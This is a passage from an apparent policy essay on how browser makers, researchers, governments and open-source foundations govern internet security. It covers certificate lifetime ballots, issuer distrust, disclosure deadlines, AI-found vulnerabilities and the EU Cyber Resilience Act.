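The Forum's voting members are issuers and the makers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates. Under its bylaws, it has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body, defines the technical format of certificates. The Forum's Baseline Requirements cover how issuers check who controls an address, how long a certificate may last and when issuers must cancel one.

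Members vote on changes by emailing a public list. A proposer needs endorsements from two other voting members, and discussion must last at least a week before the week of voting begins. Issuers and software makers vote as separate groups. Under the bylaws of the CA/Browser Forum, a ballot needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and at least half plus one of those cast by software makers. Abstentions don't count towards either figure.

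In April 2025 the members approved Apple's proposal SC-081v3, which cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted for it, none voted against, and five abstained. Seventeen of the 25 votes cast would have been enough. If all five abstainers had voted no, 83% of the issuers' votes would still have been in favour, and the issuers would still have approved it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were the only software makers to vote. All four voted yes, and three yes votes would have been enough.

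The ballot needed yes votes from three of the four browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. If two of them had voted no, it would have failed even though no issuer opposed it. Issuers would have needed 13 no votes to block it, because the 25 yes votes would then have been less than two-thirds of the 38 cast.

### Losing the vote and getting the rule

Issuers had twice rejected shorter lifetimes. In 2017, as Helme recalls in *Ballot SC22*, one issuer voted for a limit of about a year and 24 voted against. Google proposed a similar limit in 2019, and Apple and the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt endorsed it. They argued in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) that a certificate records who controlled an address on the day the issuer checked. Issuers could reuse one check for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825, so a mistake might persist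 for four and a half years. Cancelling a bad certificate early was not a reliable remedy because browsers had no dependable way to learn of the cancellation.

Chris Bailey of the issuer Entrust Datacard argued against the change. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) reported that three issuers had polled their customers and that 82% of the 3,850 organisations that replied opposed it. Most of them replaced certificates at least partly by hand. Bailey complained that the proposers had offered no comprehensive security analysis and that some members had ridiculed customers' comments, and asked for a committee that included website owners. The polls did not randomly sample website owners, and about 70% of the replies came from customers of one issuer, GoDaddy. But the proposers offered no better measure of what website owners wanted.

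All seven software makers that voted supported the ballot. Among issuers, 11 (35%) voted for it and 20 against, and it failed.

Five months later, in February 2020, Apple told a Forum meeting that its devices would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days. Entrust warned in *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) that Apple might also stop trusting the root of an issuer that broke the limit. Apple's public notice did not make this clear. In a May message to the Forum's list, *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020), an employee of the Italian company Aruba, asked Apple to publish the point, since issuers already understood that Apple would treat longer certificates as a breach of its root policy.

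Apple could impose the 398-day limit without a vote. An issuer could have kept selling two-year certificates, but its customers' sites would have stopped working properly on iPhones and Macs. By September, Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* was reporting that the limit applied to all publicly trusted certificates.

| In force from | Maximum lifetime | Who decided |
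|---|---|---|
| First Baseline Requirements | 60 months, with a later cut to 39 | The Forum |
| March 2018 | 825 days | The Forum |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple, after issuers had voted down a similar limit |
| March 2026 | 200 days | The Forum, in the 2025 ballot |
| March 2027 | 100 days | The Forum, in the 2025 ballot |
| March 2029 | 47 days | The Forum, in the 2025 ballot |

At least six issuers that voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes to a much stricter limit in 2025. Entrust and two others moved from no to abstaining. Part of the reason is probably that the 2025 ballot gave four years' notice of the final cut and automatic renewal had become more common. But issuers had also learned that a browser maker could impose a limit without them, so a no vote mattered less than before.

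### From the Forum's text to removal

The root programs make the Baseline Requirements binding by requiring issuers to comply if they want to stay on the programs' lists. Auditors then check the issuers. In an early version of Chrome's rules, preserved in Chromium's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*, Google gave priority to issuers with yearly audits under the WebTrust criteria, part of which covers the Forum's requirements. An issuer that breaks a rule has to publish an incident report explaining what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. If a browser maker loses confidence in the issuer, it can stop trusting the issuer's certificates, and visitors to sites that use them see a warning.

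Chrome's policy also requires, more broadly, that an issuer's value to users exceed the risk of keeping it on the list. This rule is very imprecise on the scale that Abbott and colleagues use, and Google both writes and applies it.

Google applied it in 2024 to Entrust, a long-established issuer with many large corporate customers. In March of that year Entrust reported on Mozilla's public incident tracker that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a link that the Forum's guidelines required. The rules gave Entrust only a few days to cancel them, but it decided at first not to. More incident reports followed. On 27 June Google announced its decision in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), citing six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress. It did not allege that anyone had used an Entrust certificate to attack a website. Entrust's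 chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the same day that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Both statements could be true, because Google's complaint was that Entrust could not be relied on to follow rules or correct its mistakes, which matters most when a mistake is dangerous.

Google blocked only new certificates, so existing sites kept working until their certificates expired. Chrome requires issuers to record certificates in public logs, which give each certificate a signed timestamp. From version 131, Chrome rejected any Entrust certificate whose earliest timestamp was later than 11 November 2024. An issuer can write a false date on a certificate, and several had done so to evade deadlines, but it cannot easily fake a timestamp from someone else's log. A company that wanted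 to keep using Entrust on its internal network could still set its own computers to trust Entrust's certificates.

The other browser makers followed. Apple's cut-off was 15 November, according to the competing issuer DigiCert, and Mozilla's was 1 December, according to the network company Cloudflare. Entrust arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another issuer, SSL.com, and early in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to the issuer Sectigo. No court or regulator took part. Entrust was still a voting member of the Forum in April 2025, when it abstained in the vote on the 47-day limit.

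Chrome has since withdrawn trust from at least three more issuers. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates issued after 31 July 2025 by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again because Google had lost confidence in their reliability.

The third was eMudhra, an Indian issuer whose failure was much more serious. On 17 October 2026 a researcher, Wayne, reported that eMudhra had generated eight of its signing keys so badly that anyone could work out the private keys, and proved it by signing a message with each one. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. eMudhra then announced that it would leave the business. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates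 included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had still not given convincing answers about how it handled its other keys, so Chrome also stopped trusting certificates under eMudhra's last remaining root if they entered the logs after 16 November.

### Fast enforcement by a few companies

The eMudhra case is good evidence that browser makers enforce the rules well. A single weak key would have let an attacker impersonate any website, and two of the four root programs acted within a day. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) notes that Chrome's block took effect without users having to update or restart the browser. A government agency probably could not match that. The process is also unusually open for one that private companies run, since the ballots, the reasons for them and the incident reports are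 public.

In the same case, the ordinary checks on eMudhra missed the fault for 18 months after the keys became recoverable in April 2025. The public logs contain no certificates signed with the weak keys in that period, which indicates that nobody attacked users of the main browsers. But much other software relies on the same roots without checking the logs or receiving the browser makers' blocks, and it stayed exposed until someone updated it.

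Website owners and users have no vote on these rules. Anyone who signs the Forum's intellectual-property agreement can become an "interested party", post to its lists and join working groups, but under the bylaws interested parties cannot vote, and the voting members can end their status at will. The arrangement does reasonably well on Schmidt's throughput legitimacy but very poorly on input legitimacy.

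A website owner who dislikes the rules also cannot avoid them, because a website needs to work in every major browser. When Google dropped Entrust, Apple and Mozilla did the same within weeks of Google's cut-off.

Google also runs one of the largest issuers, so it judges its own competitors. Its latest rule suggests that it doesn't simply favour itself. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that Chrome would stop trusting issuers' keys of a common type, P-256, from 15 March 2027. Hurst, who founded Google's issuer, counted 340 issuing certificates with such keys. About 23% of all unexpired web certificates depend on them, and Google's issuer issued roughly two-thirds of those. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains by March* (2026) reports that Microsoft Edge will apply the rule from the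 same date.

However, Google gave just over three months' notice, did not mention a Forum ballot and offered little explanation beyond "increased urgency". American security agencies had said the day before that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use, but they did not name an algorithm. The secrecy may be justified, since details could help attackers, but it means that nobody outside a small group can check whether the rule is necessary. Most website owners will be little affected, because Hurst expects hosting companies and issuers to replace the certificates at an ordinary renewal.

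### The EU's attempt to limit browsers' discretion

A legislature can override private rule-makers, and the European Union tried to override the browser makers. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification created a "qualified" website certificate, which names the legally verified person or company behind a site. National authorities decide which issuers may offer one. Browsers gave these certificates no special treatment, so website owners had little reason to buy them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Supporters argued that people have a right to know who runs a website, and that a few mostly American companies should not decide whether a European legal credential counts.

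Mozilla and many security researchers objected to the draft because it would also have stopped browsers from adding their own security requirements. A browser might then have had to keep trusting an issuer it considered unsafe because one government had approved it. Worse, a government that could put pressure on an approved issuer might obtain false certificates for any website and read the traffic of people anywhere in the EU. In November 2023 more than 300 scientists signed an open letter on these risks. DigiNotar was an awkward precedent for the Commission, since the Dutch government had used the company's certificates for public services until the break-in.

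The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, came into force in May 2024. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them. The certificates are subject to no mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. A browser maker may take precautions against a particular certificate or set of certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisory authority, the issuer and the certificate's owner in writing. If the authority investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions.

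In return, the browser makers obtained a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, preserving their freedom to secure web traffic and authenticate addresses with the technology they consider most appropriate. The Commission also said it read the duty as one to display identity, with no effect on how browsers set up encrypted connections. In practice, a site can use two certificates. The browser secures the connection using an ordinary certificate from an issuer in its root program, and uses a separate qualified certificate only to show the owner's name. Government approval therefore need not give an issuer the power to impersonate websites.

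This left the root programs in charge of encryption and gave European authorities a say over identity labels. The browser makers' protection is limited because it is in a recital, which guides courts in reading EU law but cannot override an article. The exception for precautions is also narrow, since it requires substantiated concerns about an identified set of certificates. Google dropped Entrust for a long pattern of poor conduct, without alleging a breach of any particular certificate, and the same action against an issuer's qualified certificates would be hard to justify under this exception.

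## Vulnerability disclosure: from hackers' custom to legal duty

Browser makers can punish a careless certificate issuer because they control what visitors to a website see. A researcher who finds a security flaw in someone else's software has no such control, but can publish the flaw. Software makers dislike publication enough to fix flaws they would otherwise leave alone. Researchers gradually turned this threat into a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Governments have since put parts of the custom into official rules, but mostly without the finder's freedom to publish.

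### Publish at once, report privately or keep quiet

In the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw in software often reported it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the US Defense Department funded at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passed the report to the software's maker and generally published nothing until the maker had a fix, so the maker could take as long as it liked. Bugtraq, an email list that began in 1993, let anyone post the details of a flaw immediately, a practice its users called full disclosure.

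Supporters of publishing flaws argued that attackers probably knew about many of them already, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that only embarrassment made companies act. Makers replied that publication armed people who would never have found the flaws themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". Some hackers also opposed publication, because they thought it mainly benefited companies that sold security products, and they preferred to keep flaws to themselves.

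Makers could also turn to the law. In 2002, after someone published a flaw in one of its operating systems, Hewlett-Packard threatened a small research group with legal action under American copyright law, then backed down. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from repeating a conference talk about its routers. In 2008 a federal judge temporarily barred three MIT students from presenting flaws in the Boston subway's ticket system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, defended the students, which researchers as a group could not have done. A researcher working alone could rarely predict whether a company would thank them or sue them.

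### A custom acquires deadlines

In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that anyone who found a vulnerability could adopt by linking to it in their first email to the product's maker. The University of Fribourg describes it as the first known attempt to formalise disclosure. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave the maker five working days to reply and then required an update at least every five working days. If the maker went silent, the finder could publish. If the maker cooperated, the finder was supposed to allow whatever time a fix reasonably needed. The policy encouraged makers to credit finders and strongly discouraged finders from asking for money, which might look like extortion.

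When makers wanted more than five days, Rain Forest Puppy replied that, in general, "you don't have *anything* technically". Finders were free to publish at once, so the policy offered makers a delay in return for courtesy. Version 2.0 drew on more than 400 suggestions from the community, and anyone could copy or change it. It left finders to decide whether to publish full technical details or only a warning.

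A few months later, CERT/CC changed its own practice, announcing on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks (CERT/CC, 2000). Unlike RFPolicy, which had set deadlines for the maker's replies, CERT/CC set one for the fix.

The new rule satisfied neither camp. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that attackers "don't need 45 days". Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq and had contributed to the first version of RFPolicy, attributed the change to younger staff at CERT/CC who had grown up with full disclosure. Corey Cohen, a member of CERT/CC's technical staff, said it had more to do with the need to publish a wider range of information. CERT/CC, a government-funded body, had adopted a deadline backed by publication, as its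 critics on the mailing lists had long urged.

Google's Project Zero, a team formed in 2014 to find serious flaws in any company's software, made the deadline famous by giving makers 90 days to fix them. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let makers set the timetable. Project Zero (2019) reports that under that approach many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws.

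In January 2015 Google published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, and Microsoft complained publicly. The next month Project Zero introduced a 14-day extension for makers that commit to a fix within that time. By July 2025 it had made larger exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 deadlines, extending one to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

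### One report, day by day

Project Zero reported a flaw in macOS to Apple on 30 October 2026, and its *Reporting Transparency* page lists the deadline as 28 January 2027. Under the rules in force on the day of the report, the case would proceed as follows.

- Day 0 (30 October): Project Zero sends Apple a detailed technical description and a notice of the deadline. The report stays private.
- Within a week: Project Zero announces that it has reported something in "macOS Frameworks", with the deadline but no technical details. It began doing this in 2025 because, as Willis (2025) explained, a fix often exists for some time before the companies that build products on the affected code pass it on to users.
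- Day 47 (16 December): if Apple releases a fix, Project Zero gives users 30 days to install it and publishes the details on day 77.
- Day 83 (21 January): if the fix comes only now, publication moves to day 113.
- Day 90 (28 January): if there is no fix, Project Zero publishes, unless Apple has committed to releasing one by day 104. In that case it publishes by day 120.

If Apple refused to fix the flaw, Project Zero would publish it without waiting, reasoning that a bug the maker doesn't consider a security problem doesn't need to be kept secret.

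Without a deadline, a maker that postpones a fix saves its engineers' time now, while its users bear most of the risk and never learn how long it knew about the flaw. A deadline exposes the delay on a date managers know in advance. The maker cannot refuse this penalty, so the deadline is binding in the sense used here, although no law requires anyone to meet it. The same people write and enforce the rule, unlike the scientists at Asilomar or the CA/Browser Forum.

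Makers mostly met the deadline. From the start of the extension to July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14 extra days. Only 60, or 3%, became public without a fix. Project Zero's totals imply that 35 of the 204 earlier flaws, or 17%, became public unfixed. The extension accounts for most of that improvement, since the share fixed by day 90 rose only from 83% to 85%. Project Zero also reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's figures for its own policy, with no comparison group, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that makers cannot meet a deadline.

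Google has acknowledged that, as a side effect of Project Zero's deadlines, some makers prioritized its reports at the expense of reports without a deadline. Project Zero responded that more researchers should set deadlines.

The more serious objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Project Zero replied that its reports usually describe only one part of what an attack needs, so anyone able to complete the rest could probably have found another flaw. That argument depends on attacks being hard to build.

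### What official rules kept

ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for vulnerability disclosure, appeared in 2014 and was revised in 2018. Katie Moussouris, then a security strategist at Microsoft, was one of its editors. The standard tells makers how to receive reports, reply to finders and publish advisories about fixes. Like RFPolicy, it calls for makers to answer finders, but it sets no fixed number of days for a fix and gives finders no right to publish if the maker does nothing. As with other international standards, compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

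The United States government applied the custom to itself. Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in final form in September 2020, required federal civilian agencies to publish a policy explaining which systems people may test and how to report flaws. Each agency had to promise not to pursue legal action against anyone who made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) compared each reporting channel to a local 911 service, with CISA as a backstop if an agency did not respond.

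The directive preserved more of the custom than any other official rule of the period. Agencies could ask a finder to wait for a reasonable, limited time, but could not otherwise restrict the finder from telling others. The directive set no automatic publication date, so the finder still had to decide when an agency had taken too long.

In July 2021 CISA opened a shared platform for vulnerability reports, according to Sheire's *VDP Platform 2022 Annual Report Showcases Platform's Success*. By December 2022 agencies had fixed 1,119 of 1,330 distinct, confirmed flaws, or 84%, according to MSSP Alert's *CISA*. The outsiders who reported these flaws did so under a policy that protected them from legal action by the government. In 2023 the platform sorted through more than 7,000 submissions for 51 agencies, according to The Record's *CISA*. Submissions include duplicates and mistakes, so the 7,000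 cannot be compared directly with the 1,330.

The Justice Department extended some of that protection to research on other people's systems. In May 2022 it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. The research must aim to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to make the systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy removed part of the old legal threat but created no right. The department can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Publishing the findings can be compatible with good faith, but the policy does not guarantee that prosecutors will see it that way.

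Britain was the first of these governments to set penalties for manufacturers. Since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, makers of consumer products that connect to the internet or a network must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state when a reporter will receive an acknowledgement and updates. These rules turned a courtesy that Rain Forest Puppy requested in 2000 into a legal duty. Companies can comply by following the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 29147. The maximum penalty for a breach is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

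But a manufacturer could acknowledge each report, send the promised status updates and repair nothing without breaching that duty. The regulations set no deadline for a fix and do not mention a right to publish. They also left unchanged the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers to fix flaws as well as receive reports of them.

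A contract can also take away a finder's freedom to publish. Some companies that pay for reports require a non-disclosure agreement, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications before reporting. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large companies and organisations early access to a model that is good at finding flaws. In May, amid pressure from lawmakers, Anthropic eased its limits on what they could share. Quartz (2026) quotes a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

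The volunteers who handle security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, avoid this problem by having no legal existence. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* explains that their team "is not a formal body" and therefore cannot enter non-disclosure agreements.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Disclosure deadlines were based on the assumptions that a flaw would probably stay secret for a few months and that a maker would receive a manageable number of reports. Both assumptions failed in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems became good at finding flaws.

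The effect on volunteers is well documented at curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. During 2025 curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. From March the reports were good but even more numerous, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By May more than one a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that checking reports, writing fixes and drafting advisories took up nearly all of the working day, and that the load was becoming a health concern. Every confirmed flaw of the previous few years had been of low or medium severity.

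In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. It is one of the organisations that assign the standard identifiers for flaws, and the rules for doing so required a response within 72 hours in some critical cases. Stenberg said that curl could ignore this requirement, and that the body above it could assign any identifiers needed urgently. None were needed, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes no penalty. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely.

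A disclosure deadline speeds up a maker that could have moved faster but chose not to. It does much less for a handful of volunteers who are already working as fast as they can. Curl, for example, has no parent company or foundation, and a threat of publication will not give it more developers.

The main difficulty at Linux was duplicate reports. In May 2026 its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were running the same tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Torvalds had proposed a rule that security flaws found by AI are public, and the project adopted a version of it. Finders must treat a flaw they identified with AI as already known, because several people often report the same one on the same day. They report it openly but withhold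 the code that demonstrates it. For other flaws, the team will normally hold a finished fix for no more than seven days.

Anthropic has reported more flaws than any human team could. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight, according to its public dashboard. Many of the reports were recent, however, and some may have been mistaken. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many reports it can send. It had not published some serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline, so the software's makers had not faced the penalty for missing it. In November it gave those projects another 30 days.

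Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) then shortened the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports from 1 January 2027. It argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that models can help write the fixes. Anthropic will still agree a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, suggest a fix where possible, and allow longer for software that is hard to update.

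Project Zero announced a bigger change three days earlier. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. It will publish each flaw's details a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit is 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The team also dropped the 30 days it gave users to install a fix before it published the details, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

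The new rule changes when it is in a maker's interest to finish a fix. Each entry in this table is the time between the fix and the publication of the vulnerability's details.

| Maker releases a fix on | Old rule (90 days plus 30) | 90 days, from November 2026 | 30 days, from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days | 70 days | 10 days |
| Day 47 | 30 days | 43 days | Details come out 17 days before the fix |
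| Day 83 | 30 days | 7 days | Details come out 53 days before the fix |
| Day 100, promised in advance | 20 days | Details come out 10 days before the fix | Details come out 70 days before the fix |

Under the old rule, a maker had little to gain by finishing a fix on day 20 instead of day 83. Now each day of delay gives its users one day less to update before the details are public. That period protects users less than it used to if attackers can find the flaw by studying the fix, but it still helps against those who can't.

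Makers told Project Zero that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users to published flaws while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers might fix minor flaws that had a deadline before worse ones that did not, and that a company facing an impossible date might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero therefore phased in the change. This does not fully address the worry about unfixed flaws, because AI has also weakened Project Zero's earlier argument that turning a published report into an attack takes substantial resources. The case for 30 days therefore depends on how often attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising, but its announcement gives no rate.

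Researchers still don't agree on a deadline. The security company VulnCheck gave makers 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which it revised in March 2026, while CERT/CC still gives them the 45 days it chose in 2000 in its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Because neither ISO/IEC 29147 nor the British regulations set a deadline, Google and Anthropic could shorten theirs within a week of each other, without waiting for a committee or a parliament. Project Zero consulted the makers to which it reports the most flaws, but a volunteer project that receives only an occasional report from it will face the same 30-day deadline.

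## Open-source software: how volunteers gained a category in EU law

Curl's volunteers could stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month because they had no legal duty to the companies that build on their code. Most open-source projects are in the same position. Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on, and most commercial products contain some. A legislature that wants secure products therefore has to decide who is responsible for it. The European Union decided this in 2024 with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. The first draft might have treated many open-source projects as manufacturers. After foundations that support such projects protested, legislators created a separate category, the open-source software steward, which has light duties and is exempt from fines.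 Only a legal person can be a steward, so most projects don't have one.

### Who makes the software and who answers for it

An open-source project often begins when someone publishes code they wrote to solve a problem of their own. Other people send corrections, and the founder or a small group, called the maintainers, decides which to accept and when to release a new version. Some maintainers are hobbyists and others work for companies that need the code. Contributors may live in dozens of countries, and in many projects each keeps the copyright in what they wrote. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has thousands of copyright holders, and no one can sign on behalf of all of them.

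The licence is usually the only legal link between volunteer developers and their users. It lets anyone use the code and disclaims responsibility, typically by stating that the software comes "as is". That is reasonable for somebody giving away a weekend's work, but it leaves nobody to complain to when a company builds a product on code that it did not pay for or check. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that many of the world's websites relied on. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

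### How foundations came to hold names, money and contracts

Developers who needed to accept money or sign contracts also turned to a separate legal entity, much as Debian uses one to hold its property. A loose group of programmers had been developing the Apache web server by email since 1995. When IBM decided in 1998 to build products on it, the company found no organisation to make an agreement with. The group incorporated the Apache Software Foundation the next year, partly to accept donations and partly to protect volunteers from personal lawsuits. Regular contributors sign an agreement that licenses their work to the foundation, so a company can rely on one organisation's permission instead of tracing hundreds of people.

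The Python Software Foundation was formed in 2001 to own the rights to the Python programming language, after several of its inventor's employers had ended up with the rights to earlier versions. IBM released the Eclipse programming tools in 2001 and handed them to an independent foundation in 2004, because competitors hesitated to build on a project that IBM controlled. Two industry bodies merged in 2007 to form the Linux Foundation, which employs Linus Torvalds and now hosts hundreds of other projects. Torvalds personally owns the Linux trademark.

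| Foundation | Legal form | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|
| Apache (1999) | US charity | Individual members |
| Python (2001) | US charity | Individual members |
| Eclipse (2004) | Belgian non-profit association since 2021 | The largest corporate members appoint directors; smaller members and developers elect others |
| Linux (2007) | US trade association | Mainly corporate members, the largest of which appoint their own directors |

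Owning an open-source project's trademark gives more power than owning its code, because the licence lets anyone copy the code but not use the name. When developers of the office suite OpenOffice broke with its owner, Oracle, in 2010, they could keep using the code but had to choose a new name, LibreOffice.

All four foundations depend on company money, though on different terms. An Apache sponsor gets no seat on the board, whereas a top-tier member of the Linux Foundation gets one with its membership. Public money also comes with conditions. In 2025 the Python Software Foundation, with an annual budget of about $5 million, turned down a $1.5 million US government grant to improve the security of its package index. The terms would have restricted diversity programmes in all the foundation's work, including work the grant did not pay for. NIH's condition on recombinant DNA research also extends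 to work that NIH does not fund.

### Voluntary security rules

The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed by collecting money from large technology companies for neglected projects. In 2020 it folded that effort into the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also sets out what a careful project should do. Three of its instruments matter most here:

- Scorecard (2020) is a program that examines a project's public code repository for good practices, such as having a second person review each change. It gives each practice a mark from 0 to 10 and combines the marks.
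- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021, concerns proof of where a finished program came from. At level 1 the project supplies a record of the source code and steps that produced the file. At level 2 a hosted build service signs the record, and at level 3 the service is secure enough that the project's own developers could not easily forge it.
- The Open Source Project Security Baseline (2025) is a checklist with three tiers, which asks more of projects that have more users. Even the lowest tier calls for multi-factor login for people who can change the code.

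Large technology companies have adopted these instruments most readily. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, has built SLSA records into its build service. A project that ignores all three faces no penalty from OpenSSF, but a company choosing between two libraries may prefer the one with better marks. Maintainers cannot opt out of Scorecard entirely, because anyone can run it on a public repository. OpenSSF suggests it as a framework that several foundations could share, so that manufacturers do not have to learn a different system for each component.

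There is little evidence that these practices make software safer. Nusrat Zahan and colleagues, in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), used Scorecard marks to predict the number of reported vulnerabilities in JavaScript and Python packages. Their models explained only 9 to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher overall marks had more reported vulnerabilities. Popular packages probably adopt more of the practices and attract more people looking for flaws, so the practices may still help. But a manufacturer can't treat a high mark as proof that a library is safe.

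Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the lone volunteer maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden back door, which a Microsoft engineer discovered by chance after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Part of the attack was in the release file but not in the public code, and an SLSA build record might have exposed that mismatch. The record would not have stopped a trusted maintainer from adding malicious files to the public code, which Jia Tan also did.

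Sites that distribute packages have more power than OpenSSF. In July 2022 the Python Package Index, which the Python Software Foundation runs, announced that maintainers of the most-downloaded 1% of packages would need two-factor login. One maintainer, Markus Unterwaditzer, objected that the rule took up volunteers' time for the benefit of companies. He deleted a widely used package and republished it to remove its "critical" label, and the deletion broke other people's software. Since January 2024 everyone who uploads to the index has had to use two-factor login. A maintainer who refuses can still publish elsewhere, but most Python programmers will not look there, so the foundation can bind volunteers much as browser makers bind certificate issuers.

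### The 2022 proposal and the foundations' objections

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) in September 2022. Anyone who supplied a connected product in the EU as a commercial activity would have to build it securely and repair its flaws, or risk large fines. An explanatory paragraph in the draft exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for the French free-software site LinuxFr, identifies that phrase as the main point of dispute. The draft counted charging for technical support and using software to make money from other services as signs of commercial activity. A foundation that ran paid training or collected fees from companies could not tell whether the law would treat it as a charity or a manufacturer.

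In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that it might become financially liable for any product containing Python, even though it earned nothing from those products. That month Eclipse, the Linux Foundation's European branch and other organisations sent the Commission an open letter. Free-software groups complained that the law would have a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to Wikipedia's article *Cyber Resilience Act*.

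The foundations argued that a manufacturer knows what its product is for and has revenue to pay for securing it, while someone who publishes a library can't know whether it will end up in a game or a medical device. If the law made publishers liable, some might stop offering their work in Europe, and European manufacturers would lose components they depended on.

In July 2023, the European Parliament's industry committee gave open-source groups another reason to object. Its draft would generally have classed a project as commercial if the main contributors worked for companies that could control which changes the project accepted. Many of the most important projects fit that description. The Apache Software Foundation protested publicly, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states dropped the idea before reaching agreement at the end of November.

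According to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article on an Eclipse project that helps small companies comply with the law, the main change between the early drafts and the final text was to move responsibility from open-source projects to the companies that use their software. The article credits foundations such as Eclipse and their industry partners. Aertsen, who works at NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit that writes software for the internet's address system, gives more of the credit to many independent voices in *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*. Both accounts come from people close to the campaign, but the text did change as the foundations had asked.

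### What the final law provides

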